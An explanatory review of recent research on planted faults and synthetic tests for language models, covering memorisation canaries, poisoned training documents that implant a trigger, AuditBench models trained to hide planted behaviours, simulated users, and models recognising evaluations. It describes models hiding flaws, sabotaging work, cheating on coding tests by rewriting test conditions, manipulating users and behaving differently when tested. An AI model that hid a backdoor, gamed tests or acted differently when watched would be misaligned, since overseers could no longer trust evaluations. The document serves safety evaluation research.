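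Girshovitz and colleagues do not report what share of the planted violations the code detected, so it is hard to tell how much the planting helped. The number of scripts that failed outright fell from 33 to 21 after an audit, then only to 20 after the tests on the artificial datasets. Claude Opus 4.6 both planned the violations and wrote the code, so both the code and the tests are likely to omit any assumption it misses.

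### Invented secrets

A language model that memorises a customer's account number may later reveal it to someone else. Developers can test for this without endangering a real person's data by planting canaries in the training data, which are records that contain an invented secret. After training, they try to extract the secret from the model, whereas membership inference only tests whether a record was used in training.

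Carlini and colleagues introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). In one experiment, they inserted a sequence of eight random words five times into text from Wikipedia and trained many versions of a language model with different settings. The versions varied greatly in how strongly they memorised the sequence, even when they predicted ordinary text about equally well, so a developer could choose a safer version with little loss in prediction quality.

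They measured memorisation by listing every possible secret in order of how likely the model considers it:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

With 10,000 possible four-digit codes, a code that ranks first has an exposure of 13.3 and one that ranks 100th has an exposure of 6.6. If the model has learned nothing about the code, its exposure will be below 1 about half the time.

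Canaries resemble the rare records in a dataset, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation. That makes them relevant to edge cases, but the review also reports that canary results generalise less well than those from some other measures, partly because each data owner has to design its own canaries.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much the design matters. In one experiment, they trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They added 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. In some training runs the code also appeared in the customer's question, and in others they blanked it out there. They then tested whether the model could produce the code when the question did not contain it.

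Median exposure reached the maximum after 16 appearances of each canary when the code had never appeared in the question, but stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances when it had. In the second case, the model had learned to copy the code from the question rather than memorise it. When the team put a different code in the question, the model copied that one every time. An auditor who left the code in the question during the test would have mistaken this copying for memorisation.

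A canary's exposure also depended on how often the other canaries appeared in the training data. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries appeared four times, but reached the maximum exposure when some of the others appeared more often. The effect of timing depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. With a constant learning rate, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if they came early in training and 13.29 if they came late. With a learning rate that shrank during training, the medians were 8.76 for early canaries and 1.32 for late ones.

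A low reading from one kind of canary is therefore weak evidence that real records are safe. Suppose a helpline trains a model on callers' messages and staff replies. If a reply repeats a phone number from the message, that number is like a canary's visible code. The model is much more likely to memorise a case number that appears only in the reply, which is like a hidden code. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with visible, hidden and replaced secrets, and varying the timing and the other canaries.

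### Poisoned documents

Outsiders can plant faults too, by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many such documents an attacker would need (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained 72 language models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

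The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. It worked even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so that the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. In fine-tuning experiments that taught models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success also depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

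The experiment measured the effect of the poisoned documents and did not test whether anyone could find them, but finding them would probably be hard. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, only 1.6 in every million would be poisoned. Someone who read 100,000 documents at random would have about a 15% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A filter that caught all 250 but also flagged 0.1% of the clean documents would produce about 155,000 false alarms. Testing the finished model would not help much either, unless the test included the trigger phrase.

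Souly and colleagues did not check whether the fault would remain after the safety training that normally follows. In a related experiment, a phrase made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

### Flaws trained into a model

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues had teams search for a flaw that other researchers had trained into a language model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extends this to 56 models, enough to compare search methods. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring to users even when they are wrong. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through synthetic documents, then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit it.

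An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which used another model to write a wide variety of prompts, raised this above 50%. The investigator easily found flattery, which appeared in nearly every reply, but often missed behaviours that appeared only in certain contexts.

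These rates are less precise than the number of attempts suggests, because the whole collection contains only 14 different behaviours.

### Whether planted faults are easier to find

Critics object that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. *AuditBench* partly supports this objection, because its results depended on how the behaviour was planted. The investigator found a behaviour much more easily when the team had planted it with synthetic documents than with example conversations. Before being trained not to confess, models that had learned their behaviour from documents admitted it in response to about 51% of prompts, compared with 9% for models that had learned it from conversations.

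In one case, the training that planted a flaw also exposed it. The model gave only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Its training conversations had featured users who said they worked at Anthropic, so when the investigator had the model write messages that a user might send, some came from people who said they worked there. A flaw that developed during ordinary training might not leave such an obvious clue.

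Researchers can also choose how well a planted flaw is hidden. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to conceal the sabotage. Finding all three would be little evidence that the same methods could catch a model that did try to hide.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, July 2026) describes scanners that look for flaws in tests of AI agents. The team used the same scanners on both planted and natural flaws. Each scanner is a language model that reads the transcript of an agent's attempt at a task and looks for one kind of flaw, such as a broken tool or an answer that the agent could find without doing the work. Few of the transcripts available during development contained clear flaws, so the team planted some by disabling tools, removing instructions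 about the format of an answer or giving the agent the answer in advance.

The scanner for leaked answers almost always caught the planted cases in which the agent was told to reveal that it knew the answer or to search for it online. Mohl and colleagues considered these cases much less realistic. When the agent had the answer but no such instructions, the transcript rarely showed the leak clearly. Some agents ignored the answer, worked honestly and even failed the task. Of 32 natural cases that human reviewers had identified, the scanner caught 15 when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17 on GPT-5.4. Planted faults can therefore be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, depending on how researchers make them.

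The team left the planted faults out of the final evaluation. The paper gives no explicit reason, but there are several good ones. The team had already used planted faults to improve the scanners, so the scanners could have scored well on more of them just by recognising how the team planted faults. The score would also have depended on the mix of obvious and subtle cases. Attempts to plant a fault sometimes failed, too. When reviewers checked 15 tasks from which a model had removed the format instructions, they found a clear flaw in only 13. And if an agent ignores a leaked answer, the transcript may contain nothing for a scanner to find, so it would be unfair to count that as a miss.

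The final evaluation used only natural flaws. The table shows the share each scanner caught, with 95% confidence intervals. The team deliberately reviewed a larger share of flagged transcripts than of unflagged ones, so it adjusted the percentages to represent the full collection.

| Flaw in the test | Confirmed cases | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can find the answer without doing the task | 62 | 70% (58–84%) | 42% (33–53%) |
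| Unclear answer format | 20 | 25% (13–51%) | 45% (27–70%) |
| Answer is easy to guess | 19 | 93% (80–100%) | 44% (29–64%) |
| Broken tool | 10 | 74% (42–100%) | 17% (0–46%) |

The main disadvantage of natural faults is that there are too few of them, as the wide intervals show. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed cases of each flaw. If a flaw occurs in 10% of transcripts, finding 100 cases would require reading about 1,000 transcripts.

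Natural faults also come without a complete list of the flaws present, which planting would provide. The reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts when they graded the final set, which may have made them more likely to agree. If the reviewers and a scanner both overlooked a flaw, it did not count as a miss, so the true detection rates may be lower than those in the table.

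## Studies that compare simulated users with real people

Planted faults test the checks inside a pipeline. Testing how a chatbot handles a whole conversation also requires a user, which developers usually simulate with another language model in large tests. In several 2026 studies, researchers compared these simulated users with real people.

### How a simulated user works

The developer gives a language model a persona and a goal. In one shopping task, for example, the model plays a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, or just the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The model writes an opening message, the chatbot replies, and the model writes its next message based on the conversation so far. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or the conversation reaches a length limit. A program then checks whether the chatbot did what the customer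 wanted. Some developers also have the simulated user fill in a satisfaction survey.

A simulated user can mislead the developer by writing messages that people wouldn't write or by rating the chatbot differently than people would. Simulating a user is harder than using a persona to write a single harmful message, because the simulated user has to react to whatever the chatbot does. Most of the models that simulate users were trained to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly to play an impatient customer.

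### Shopping tasks in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used retail tasks from τ-Bench, a public test of customer-service agents. The agent can look up and change a shop's records. It succeeds if the final records are exactly right and it has given the customer all the information requested. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both the agent and the simulated customer.

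The team ran each task five times with simulated customers and sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels, from no successes to five. It then picked three tasks from each level and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. Most groups had about 40 people, who did four tasks each. The team summarised the difference between people and simulated users as

average gap = Σ wᵢ · |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|

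where each rate is for difficulty level i and wᵢ is that level's share of the human attempts.

For US participants, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points. Testing with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded 0% of the time with simulated users and 30.8% with people. It overestimated performance on moderately hard tasks, where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people.

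The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to the study's design, because the team used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated scores. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked and would have had some successes in new simulated runs too. This can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The agent averaged about 68% over all 115 retail tasks, so the tasks that scored 60% should have scored slightly higher in a rerun, if anything.

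Simulated users represented some groups better than others. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

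The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between the two American groups was not. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% by speakers of African American English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people that age spoke African American English. All the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American English speakers were Black, so the study can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups. A developer who tested only with simulated users would not have seen this disparity.

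Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to see who had caused each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the conversations with simulated users but only 24% of those with people, where the customer alone was at fault in 62%. The researchers see this as evidence that simulations hide the ambiguity and misunderstanding that people bring to a conversation. That is partly right, but some of these failures would not occur in a real shop. The participants were following written instructions about somebody else's shopping, whereas a real customer may explain a request badly but is unlikely to misread their own wishes.

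Two attempts to improve the simulation had mixed results. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite reduced the average gap for speakers of African American English and for Indians and Kenyans, but increased it for Nigerians and for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the gap for Indians by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

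### A larger comparison with 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 165 τ-Bench shopping and air travel tasks with 451 people in the United States as the customers, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models in that role. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". In one task, where a customer wants to return an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed only those and had to try again after an error. As the simulated customer, GPT-4o answered in full sentences, added that it had no order number and finished in three turns, while the person took eight. About 29% of people's messages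 had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also used more accusatory language when things went wrong, whereas simulators tended to suggest an alternative politely.

Four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human produced lower success rates than real people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low rates to trouble following complicated instructions, so the rates aren't evidence that these models are more realistic. One of the four, UserLM, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

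A simulator can also produce realistic success rates without behaving realistically. When the researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty, the success rates of different groups of people differed by 8.1 percentage points on average. Success rates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the simulator were just as close to the human rates. But Claude scored 60 out of 100, fourth from the bottom, on an overall index of similarity to people that combines conversational behaviour, success rates and survey answers. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76, and people compared with other people scored 93. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers.

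The simulators rated the agent more favorably than people did. After reading the conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human representative higher than the participants had by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. Participants also thought that the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. The success rates in both studies measure whether the agent left the records in the expected state, which is not always what a customer cares about.

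On 50 of the tasks, the team prompted GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The simulated customer became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but it also sounded unsure roughly twice as often as they did and expressed no more frustration than before. The average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

### Whether the two studies conflict

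One study found that simulated users understate performance on hard tasks, and the other found that they overstate it overall. Both findings can be true because the studies used different mixes of tasks.

| | 18-task study | 165-task study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Shopping, equal numbers at six difficulty levels | Shopping and air travel, full set |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with US participants | 45.2% | 63.6% |
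| Success with simulated users | 50.0% | Up to 77.8% |

Simulated users also inflated the overall rate in the smaller study, by about five points, even though a sixth of its tasks were ones the agent had never completed with a simulated user. Without those tasks, the averages would be 60% with simulated users and about 48% with people. This 12-point gap is close to the largest gap in the bigger study, although its exact size depends on how the team chose the tasks.

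How human mistakes were handled may explain some of the remaining difference. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen the human conversations and kept only those where the participant played the role and answered the survey properly. This probably raised the human success rate by removing people who had ignored the instructions.

Neither study shows whether simulated users rank agents correctly, because people talked to only one agent in each. The larger study repeated some of its simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent but collected no new human conversations. The ranking could be wrong if one agent is good at getting information from terse customers and another depends on customers volunteering it. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

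### A framework for comparing conversations

Shopping tasks have a correct outcome, but most conversations with chatbots do not. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, therefore compare how people and simulated users talk. Their framework, called realsim, works as follows:

1. It takes about 1,000 real conversations from two public collections, covering 16 subjects such as travel, job applications and mental health.
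2. A language model summarises what each user was trying to do.
3. A simulated user gets the same goal and holds a new conversation with a chatbot.
4. Software labels both versions on eight features: what the user asks for, feedback to the chatbot, emotion, personal details, knowledge of the subject, length, vocabulary and readability, and errors.
5. The researchers compare how often each label occurs in the two sets.

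The last step can reveal faults that nobody would notice in a single conversation. For example, it would be unrealistic for a thousand simulated users to all be cheerful and thank the chatbot, even though any one of them would seem realistic.

Liu and colleagues compared seven user simulators with real users. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o mini wrote 418 when told only to act as a human user, and GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when given a detailed persona. Simulated users generally gave more praise and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. Most also made fewer grammatical mistakes.

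Detailed personas made all three models that were given them disclose personal information less realistically. A model told that it is a newly diagnosed diabetic apparently tends to mention the diagnosis, while many real patients would just ask their question.

UserLM, which was trained on real users' messages, came closest to people on most of the features, although it wrote too little and used a narrow vocabulary. It had an advantage because some of its training conversations came from the same collection as the test. In the shopping study, the same model sometimes wrote as if it were a customer service agent. A simulator that is realistic in one setting may therefore be a poor choice in another, and developers need to check it against conversations like the ones they plan to simulate.

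These three studies mostly concern ordinary users. Participants in the shopping studies pretended to return goods or change flights. Only 62 of the 1,001 conversations in realsim are about mental health, and the researchers used only the non-toxic part of one of the two collections. The results provide little evidence about how well a model can imitate someone who is suicidal or trying to hurt another person.

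### Generated and authentic bullying

*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to harmful behaviour. It compares group chats about bullying written by teenagers with chats generated by GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-2 and Llama 3.3. The "authentic" chats are also role-play, for which researchers had given teenagers roles such as bully, victim or supporter and a situation to act out, such as an embarrassing video that spreads online. There are only ten of these chats, with 2,192 messages, compared with 40 chats from each model. The models wrote every participant's messages, so the study tests how they portray bullying, not how well they respond to another party.

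In all three models' chats, as in the teenagers', bullies gave more orders, made more accusations and used more toxic language than victims. GPT-4o toned down the bullying, while Grok exaggerated it. The profanity rate for bullies was 8.7% in the teenagers' chats and 37.6% in Grok's. Llama came closest to the teenagers' overall level of toxicity but made the roles too similar.

The models also simplified the other participants. In the teenagers' chats, apologies and defensive remarks made up about 25% of the counted contributions from the victim's supporters, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, 81% for Llama and 99% for Grok. Some of the teenage supporters made jokes, but the simulated ones hardly ever did. Toxicity in the teenagers' chats rose and fell several times, and none of the models reproduced both its level and this pattern.

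Three researchers then rated short extracts without knowing where they came from. They found bullying in all the extracts from the teenagers, Grok and Llama, but in only two thirds of those from GPT-4o, even though it had been instructed to include bullying. They also rated the behaviour of Grok's characters as slightly more plausible for their roles than the teenagers' behaviour (4.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5). Readers may accept an exaggerated bully because it matches what they expect, so human approval is a weak check on this kind of data.

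These errors would bias a test of a bullying filter in opposite directions. Grok's chats would probably make the filter look too good, because open abuse is easy to detect. GPT-4o's chats would make it look too bad if the developer assumed that every chat contained bullying, because the developer would then count some correct decisions as misses. Ten role-played chats are too few to show how large either error would be on real messages.

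### Simulated targets of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used simulated people as the targets of a manipulative chatbot, whereas the models in the bullying study wrote the aggressors' messages. The Google DeepMind team mainly studied real people, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive and didn't mention those tactics. A comparison group read information cards instead.

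The team also generated conversations about public policy between the chatbot and simulated participants. This was a cheap way to get more conversations, and it let them give the chatbot more adversarial instructions than they could ethically use on people. They used a language model to judge how many of the chatbot's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic.

| Chatbot's instructions | With people | With simulated participants |
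|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Argue for one side, tactics not mentioned | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the rates with simulated participants are more than twice as high. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that simulated participants behaved differently from people. That is plausible, particularly since half of them were told to resist the chatbot's suggestions, which could have led it to apply more pressure. But if the chatbot also had harsher instructions in the simulations, that could explain some or all of the increase. To separate these causes, the team would need to give the chatbot the same instructions with people and simulated participants.

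The judge adds some uncertainty to both columns. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

The paper reports changes of belief only for real people, and these changes did not correspond to the number of manipulative tactics. On public policy, people whose initial view opposed the chatbot's goal were more likely to change sides after talking to it than after reading the cards. Their odds of changing sides were 2.1 times as high when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate and 1.8 times as high when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appeals to fear and guilt, among the most common tactics, were associated with less change of belief. A developer who had only the simulated conversations might have concluded that the chatbot with instructions to manipulate was about three times as dangerous as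 the one without them.

Simulated participants could not have settled this question, because their personas largely fixed the answer. The four personas combined high or low expertise with high or low resistance. The low-resistance instructions describe a participant who tends to accept the chatbot's advice, so if that participant changes its mind, this shows only that the model followed its instructions.

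### Vulnerable and hostile users

Simulators are most likely to misrepresent the users whom stress tests most need to represent. A person in crisis may write a few words, hint at the problem, deny it when asked, or leave. The simulators in these studies tended to explain themselves fully, answer questions and thank the chatbot. A chatbot that recognises suicidal thinking when a simulated user states it openly may still miss it in someone who writes "can't sleep again". Simulators also performed poorly for some dialects, and nobody has shown that they represent distressed speakers of those dialects any better than they represent shoppers.

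Safety training can make a model play hostile users too mildly, while a less restricted model may turn them into caricatures. Prompting doesn't reliably fix this. For example, the attempt to make simulated shoppers more frustrated failed. Real attackers also have their own goals and may return for days with new ideas, whereas a simulated attacker usually stops when the conversation reaches its limit.

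Developers can't correct for these problems with a standard adjustment, because the errors run in different directions. Cooperative simulated shoppers made the agent look better than it was with real people, while the chatbot showed more bad behaviour with simulated targets of manipulation than with real ones. The size of the error also varied with the simulator, the task and the group of people.

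A simulated user that sounds stilted can still expose a fault in a chatbot. But a test that finds no faults is much weaker evidence that there are none, even if the chatbot never detects that the user is simulated. Developers could strengthen that evidence by varying how much each simulated user discloses, and by including users who give one-word answers, contradict themselves or ignore the chatbot's questions.

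Simulated users in crisis are harder to check against real people than simulated shoppers are, because researchers can't ethically recruit people in crisis, and a clinician or actor who plays one is also a simulation. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of manipulation of vulnerable people to future work. A company that already holds conversations with users in crisis could apply a method like realsim to them, with the users' permission and identifying details removed. It could then measure how often these users state the problem openly, how soon they do so and how many leave before they do. The sample would exclude users who refused permission, and they may be the ones who disclose least.

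## Tests of whether models can tell synthetic situations from real ones

A chatbot may notice something odd about a simulated user. If it then behaves differently than it would with a real person, the test gives the wrong result even when the scenario is well chosen. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness."

The usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, which makes them look safer than they are. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model could also behave worse if it realizes that nobody in a simulation can get hurt.

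Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a task called Donation Bet, which measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. Telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. However, an explicit announcement is a much stronger hint than an oddly worded message, so this result doesn't show how models act on their own suspicions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that inserted or removed remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. In one experiment, this changed how often the model took covert actions, but in another, on open models, it had little effect on the answers.

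Even the possibility that a model recognises a test can make the results hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could not fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because of this problem, known as evaluation awareness, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*.

### How Petri and Bloom build a test

Much of this research uses Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Building a test by hand means creating the files, emails and tools, running the model, reading the transcripts and adding up the results. Petri automates all four steps:

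1. A researcher writes a seed, a short description of a situation. In one, a coding assistant learns that a newer model is about to replace it.
2. A language model called the auditor writes the target model's standing instructions (its system prompt) and defines the tools it can use.
3. The auditor plays the user. When the target uses a tool, for example to open a file, the auditor also invents the result.
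4. If the target refuses or mentions being tested, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deceiving the user.

Going back complicates scoring because one audit can contain several versions of a conversation. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore report separately whether a behaviour occurred in the last version, whether it occurred in any version, and in what share of versions it occurred.

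Petri is used to explore what a model might do. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, in four stages. In the first, a model studies a description of the behaviour. The second stage invents many scenarios that might provoke it, the third plays them out with the target, and in the fourth a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is usually the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

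To check Bloom, the team instructed ten models to behave unusually, such as by flattering users, and compared them with the same models without those instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the unmodified model promoted itself as much as the modified one. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

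But the share depends on how the researcher sets Bloom up. In a test of whether models favour themselves, the team varied how much reasoning the testing model did and compared the resulting rankings of the target models. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the same model ranked as least biased in nearly every version. Bloom's rates describe the scenarios it generates, and Gupta and colleagues recommend always publishing the rates with the settings that produced them.

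### Spoken, prompted and hidden recognition

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's replies and written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 had a detection rate of 45.5%, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet its rate of spontaneous remarks was lower, at 2.3% compared with 11.0%, according to Donnelly and colleagues. Counting only the remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware.

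A model's remarks that it may be in a test are more informative when the developer also counts them in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison and finds similar rates in safety tests and on deployment prompts, except in tests that use jailbreaks. The developers caution that a model may recognize a test without saying so.

Asking a model directly whether a transcript is a test gives a rough upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models separated them with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best within its family. The scores also depended on which model had written the replies in the real transcripts. Every judge found conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like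 ordinary use. A developer who compares tests of one model with real conversations from another may therefore be measuring writing style as well as realism.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal states. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use these states to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each. This shows that the internal states differ between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the model has recognised a particular prompt as a test.

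Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They checked three families of interpretability tools against the sign, and none detected it reliably. But the sign is an imperfect label. With the system prompt intended for the training, it appeared on 99.7% of answers to the MMLU exam but only 5% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. The model may not have recognised those requests as tests, or it may have learned mainly to mark exam questions.

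### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, compare transcripts in pairs. They show a judge model one audit and one real transcript and ask which is more likely to come from a real user. After repeating this with many real transcripts, they calculate

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the audit as real / all pairs

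If the judge picks the audit as the real one in 8 of 25 pairs, the rate is 32%. A rate of 50% is parity, where the judge does no better than guessing, and a rate near zero means it almost always spots the audit. Even at parity, a measured failure rate could still be far off.

The team preferred comparing transcripts in pairs because a judge that rated them one at a time sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. Its ratings also clustered around a few values, so they could not show small improvements.

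### Real prompts, tools and code

By default, Petri's auditor invents the target's system prompt, tools and code, and a capable model may notice that they look artificial. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real ones to copy or adapt, and used the measure to test whether this helped.

The five scenarios tested whether a coding assistant cheats. The auditor asked it to fix a real bug and make a failing test pass without changing the test. One of the test's conditions was impossible to meet, so the assistant could either admit this or cheat, for example by rewriting the condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. Across 50 audits per setup, the realism win rate rose from 4.6% with standard Petri to 32.8% with the real materials. The judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often with the real materials. It flagged contradictions between tool results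 slightly more often, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated environment.

The rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring because it gives no sign that the less realistic audits had greatly understated cheating. But if the model cheated in about half the audits, a comparison of 50 audits with 50 others would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so it could easily miss a moderate change. The judge still identified the audit in about two thirds of pairs. If the model recognised most audits in both conditions, its behaviour would stay the same even if recognition strongly affected it. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure which situation it is in.

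They repeated the experiment with Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating. It cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the difference was too uncertain to draw a conclusion. Neither experiment tested whether a model hides other kinds of bad behaviour, such as resisting a shutdown.

### Realistic messages in unrealistic conversations

Coding audits can borrow plenty of material, but in an ordinary chat the target's input is mostly the user's messages. In a companion experiment, the same team tried to make these messages more realistic by using base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as assistants. They trained two of the models on thousands of short descriptions, each paired with a real first message from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They did not train the third, Llama 3.1 405B, but included many such pairs in its prompt.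 Given a new description, all three wrote messages that were much harder to tell from real ones than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary chat model.

The team then let Petri's auditor request messages from the Llama model in five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The realism win rate for the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, close to parity, but the rate for whole conversations did not improve.

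The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the new tool, the share of transcripts in which it cited unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% to 7%. It still often objected to the harmful subject and to the tidy storyline of steadily escalating troubles. The judge rarely mentioned a tidy storyline when it mistook a real conversation for a test, so the tidiness was probably a genuine flaw in the audits. Auditors could perhaps correct it by letting users change the subject or leave questions unanswered. The harmful subject was a less reliable clue, because the judge also cited it when mistaking real conversations for tests.

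### Suspicion of genuine harmful conversations

Kissane and colleagues had the judge compare real conversations with one another. Sonnet 4.5 rated coding sessions the most realistic, conversations with vulnerable users less so, and harmful requests the least. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered real harmful requests from WildChat, about 1% of their responses mentioned that the model might be in a test.

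A low win rate for a synthetic suicide conversation may therefore reflect its subject rather than a fault in the writing. The fairest comparison would be with real conversations about suicide, but developers often can't get them. Even ordinary real transcripts may not score exactly 50%. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), ten real coding sessions averaged 43% against a set of 30 others. The right target for a synthetic transcript is the score of similar real ones.

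Souly and colleagues distinguish between models recognising a test from its task and recognising it from its environment, such as implausible tool results. They summarised real coding requests from their own institute and had an auditor simulate them with a realistic system prompt and tools. When shown these simulations beside the original sessions, most models identified the simulation no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model could still tell the audits from ordinary work.

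Making the surroundings more realistic does little to make a suspicious task convincing. In a shutdown scenario, Kissane and colleagues got a win rate near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the seed to make the story more plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes a similar difficulty with short prompts that set a model's goal against outside pressure, a combination that is common in tests but rare elsewhere.

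A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts test results less if it also occurs in deployment. If a chatbot suspects that real users in crisis are testers, a synthetic crisis that arouses the same suspicion may predict its behaviour quite well. Clues that appear only in the synthetic version are a greater problem.

### How the choice of judge and the order affect the score

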